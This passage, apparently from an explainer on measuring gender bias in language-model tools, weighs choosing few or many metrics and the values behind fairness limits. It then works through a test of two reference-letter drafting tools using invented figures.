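Bouchard advises testers to concentrate on the metrics relevant to their use case. Czarnowska and colleagues also prefer to choose metrics based on the question the tester wants to answer, rather than report every metric available. Orgad and Belinkov, however, want researchers to measure gender bias in several ways, and Felkner and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of test.

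The two kinds of advice help avoid different mistakes. Orgad and Belinkov treat each metric as reflecting a different definition of gender bias, so each added metric adds a definition. If nobody cares about that definition, it only makes the results harder to read. But once a tester has settled on a question, relying on one metric means that its defects can distort the answer. For example, Felkner and colleagues found that their entailment scores were sensitive to the wording of the counter-stereotypical sentences.

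A tester can choose the harms first and then use two measures for each important harm, with methods as different as possible. The tester should fix the list of measures before seeing any results and report every score, so that nobody can quietly drop an unwelcome one. The right length for the list depends on who is testing. Researchers who propose a general method for reducing bias don't know where others will use it, so they need to cover many definitions of bias. An employer with one system and one decision needs far fewer.

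Each extra measure costs money and adds another chance of a false alarm, so someone has to decide which harms to leave out, and they can't make that decision from statistics alone.

### Who decides what is fair

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are disputes about values. For instance, no calculation could settle whether ProPublica or the maker of COMPAS had the right standard for the tool. They add that presenting such a disagreement as mathematics makes it less accessible to the people with the most at stake.

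Luo and colleagues had 26 people with no expertise in AI choose fairness metrics for a model that rates people's credit as good or bad. Each participant met a researcher in person and thought aloud while using a prototype tool. The data had 20 features, of which only age and gender are legally protected. Participants chose the features on which they wanted the model to be fair, ranked them, matched them with fairness metrics and set the largest gap they would accept.

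Experts often apply one metric to every protected feature, whereas participants tailored the metric to the context and even preferred to design their own. They also wanted fairness on many features that the law does not protect. The limits they set on gaps between groups varied but were stricter than the usual ones, which Luo and colleagues give as a ratio of at least 80% between groups' selection rates or a difference of at most 10 percentage points.

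The study was small and concerned a hypothetical lender, so it cannot show how common these views are. People may also set strict limits more readily when someone else has to meet them. But participants given the same data and scenario still set different limits, as one would expect if the choice is partly a value judgement. It seems sensible to ask the people affected which harms matter and how large a gap is tolerable, and then have a tester find formulas to match.

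### A worked choice: drafting reference letters

Suppose a university is choosing between two tools that draft reference letters and wants to test them for gender bias. A lecturer enters a student's name, pronouns and achievements, the tool writes a draft, and the lecturer edits it. All the figures below are invented.

The lecturer uses the tool, but the harm falls on the students, who may never see the letters. The most serious harm is allocational, because a student who gets a weaker letter for the same achievements may lose a job or a place on a course. The tools could also stereotype students, by praising women as kind and men as brilliant, or work badly for students who use the pronoun "they". Equal achievements should produce equally strong letters, so the ideal gap is zero.

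In Bouchard's framework, this is text generation with gender in the prompts, so the tester should consider toxicity, stereotyping and whether the output changes when the gender does. Bouchard suggests that testing may be unnecessary when a person reviews every output. That exception shouldn't apply here, because a lecturer who reads one letter at a time cannot see what the tool would have written about a student of another gender.

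The tester lists the candidates and decides on each:

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT on the model's embeddings | Reject | May not predict bias in the letters |
| WinoBias | Reject | Tests pronoun resolution, not praise |
| BOLD | Reject | Its gender prompts are about actors |
| Toxicity of the letters | Quick check | Both tools will probably score near zero |
| Sentiment of the letters | Reject | "Kind" and "brilliant" are both positive |
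| Similarity of paired letters | Reject | Does not show which letter is stronger |
| Readers' preference between paired letters | Main measure | Closest to the decision that affects students |
| Share of achievements mentioned | Keep | Detects poor service to any group |
| Words about ability and warmth | Keep | Detects stereotyped praise |

The first rejection rests on the results of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, and the vendors might not allow access to the embeddings anyway.

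For the main measure, each tool writes letters about a man and a woman from the same list of achievements. The tester replaces names and pronouns with neutral wording, so that the readers' own views of men and women have less influence. People who regularly assess applications then say which letter is stronger. The score is

preference gap = (pairs where the man's letter wins − pairs where the woman's letter wins) / all pairs.

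In a trial of 200 pairs from Tool A, the man's letter wins 92 times, the woman's wins 68 times, and 40 pairs are tied. The gap is 24/200 = 0.12 in favour of men, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.24, too wide for a decision. Halving its width takes four times as many pairs, so the university plans to use 800 for each tool.

Before the full test, the tester checks the measure. Two readers judge the same sample of pairs. If they hardly agree, the scores mostly reflect personal taste, and the readers need clearer instructions. To check validity, the tester takes 50 letters and weakens a copy of each, for instance by changing "the best student I have taught" to "a pleasure to teach". If readers don't usually prefer the originals, the measure cannot detect the harm it is meant to capture.

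The word counts need particular care, because the word-list version of Guey and colleagues' reference-letter measure was too unreliable to rank models. The university has far more letters, but it should still split them in half and check that both halves give the same result. It should also report the letters' length. Ten words about ability in a 400-word letter is the same rate as five in a 200-word letter, but the student with the shorter letter has received half as much praise.

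An average preference can also miss differences among the highest-rated letters, which decide who gets a place. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* showed that average gaps have this weakness. The readers therefore also grade each letter, and the tester compares the number of letters about men and about women in the top tenth.

Students and admissions staff set two limits before the full test. The preference gap must lie within 0.10 of zero, including its confidence interval, and the share of achievements mentioned must not differ between any two groups by more than 5 percentage points. These are the results:

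| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference gap (plus favours men) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.06 to 0.18 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| Achievements mentioned, "he" and "she" | 89% | 90% |
| Achievements mentioned, "they" | 88% | 78% |

Tool B passes the first limit and fails the second, while Tool A does the reverse. A university that had tested only men and women would have bought Tool B and given weaker letters to students who use "they". Since neither tool passes both limits, the university can ask the vendors for improvements. It can then test the new versions on fresh lists of achievements, because a vendor could tune a tool to the old ones.

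The university's report should give each planned result separately, with its confidence interval, including the grades, the word counts and any letters a tool refused to write. It should also name the version of each tool, describe the readers and the prompts, and say who set the limits. It should state that the test covered only the drafts. Lecturers may already describe women's achievements less generously in their notes, or may introduce a difference when they edit the drafts, and finding out would require comparing the notes with the finished letters.
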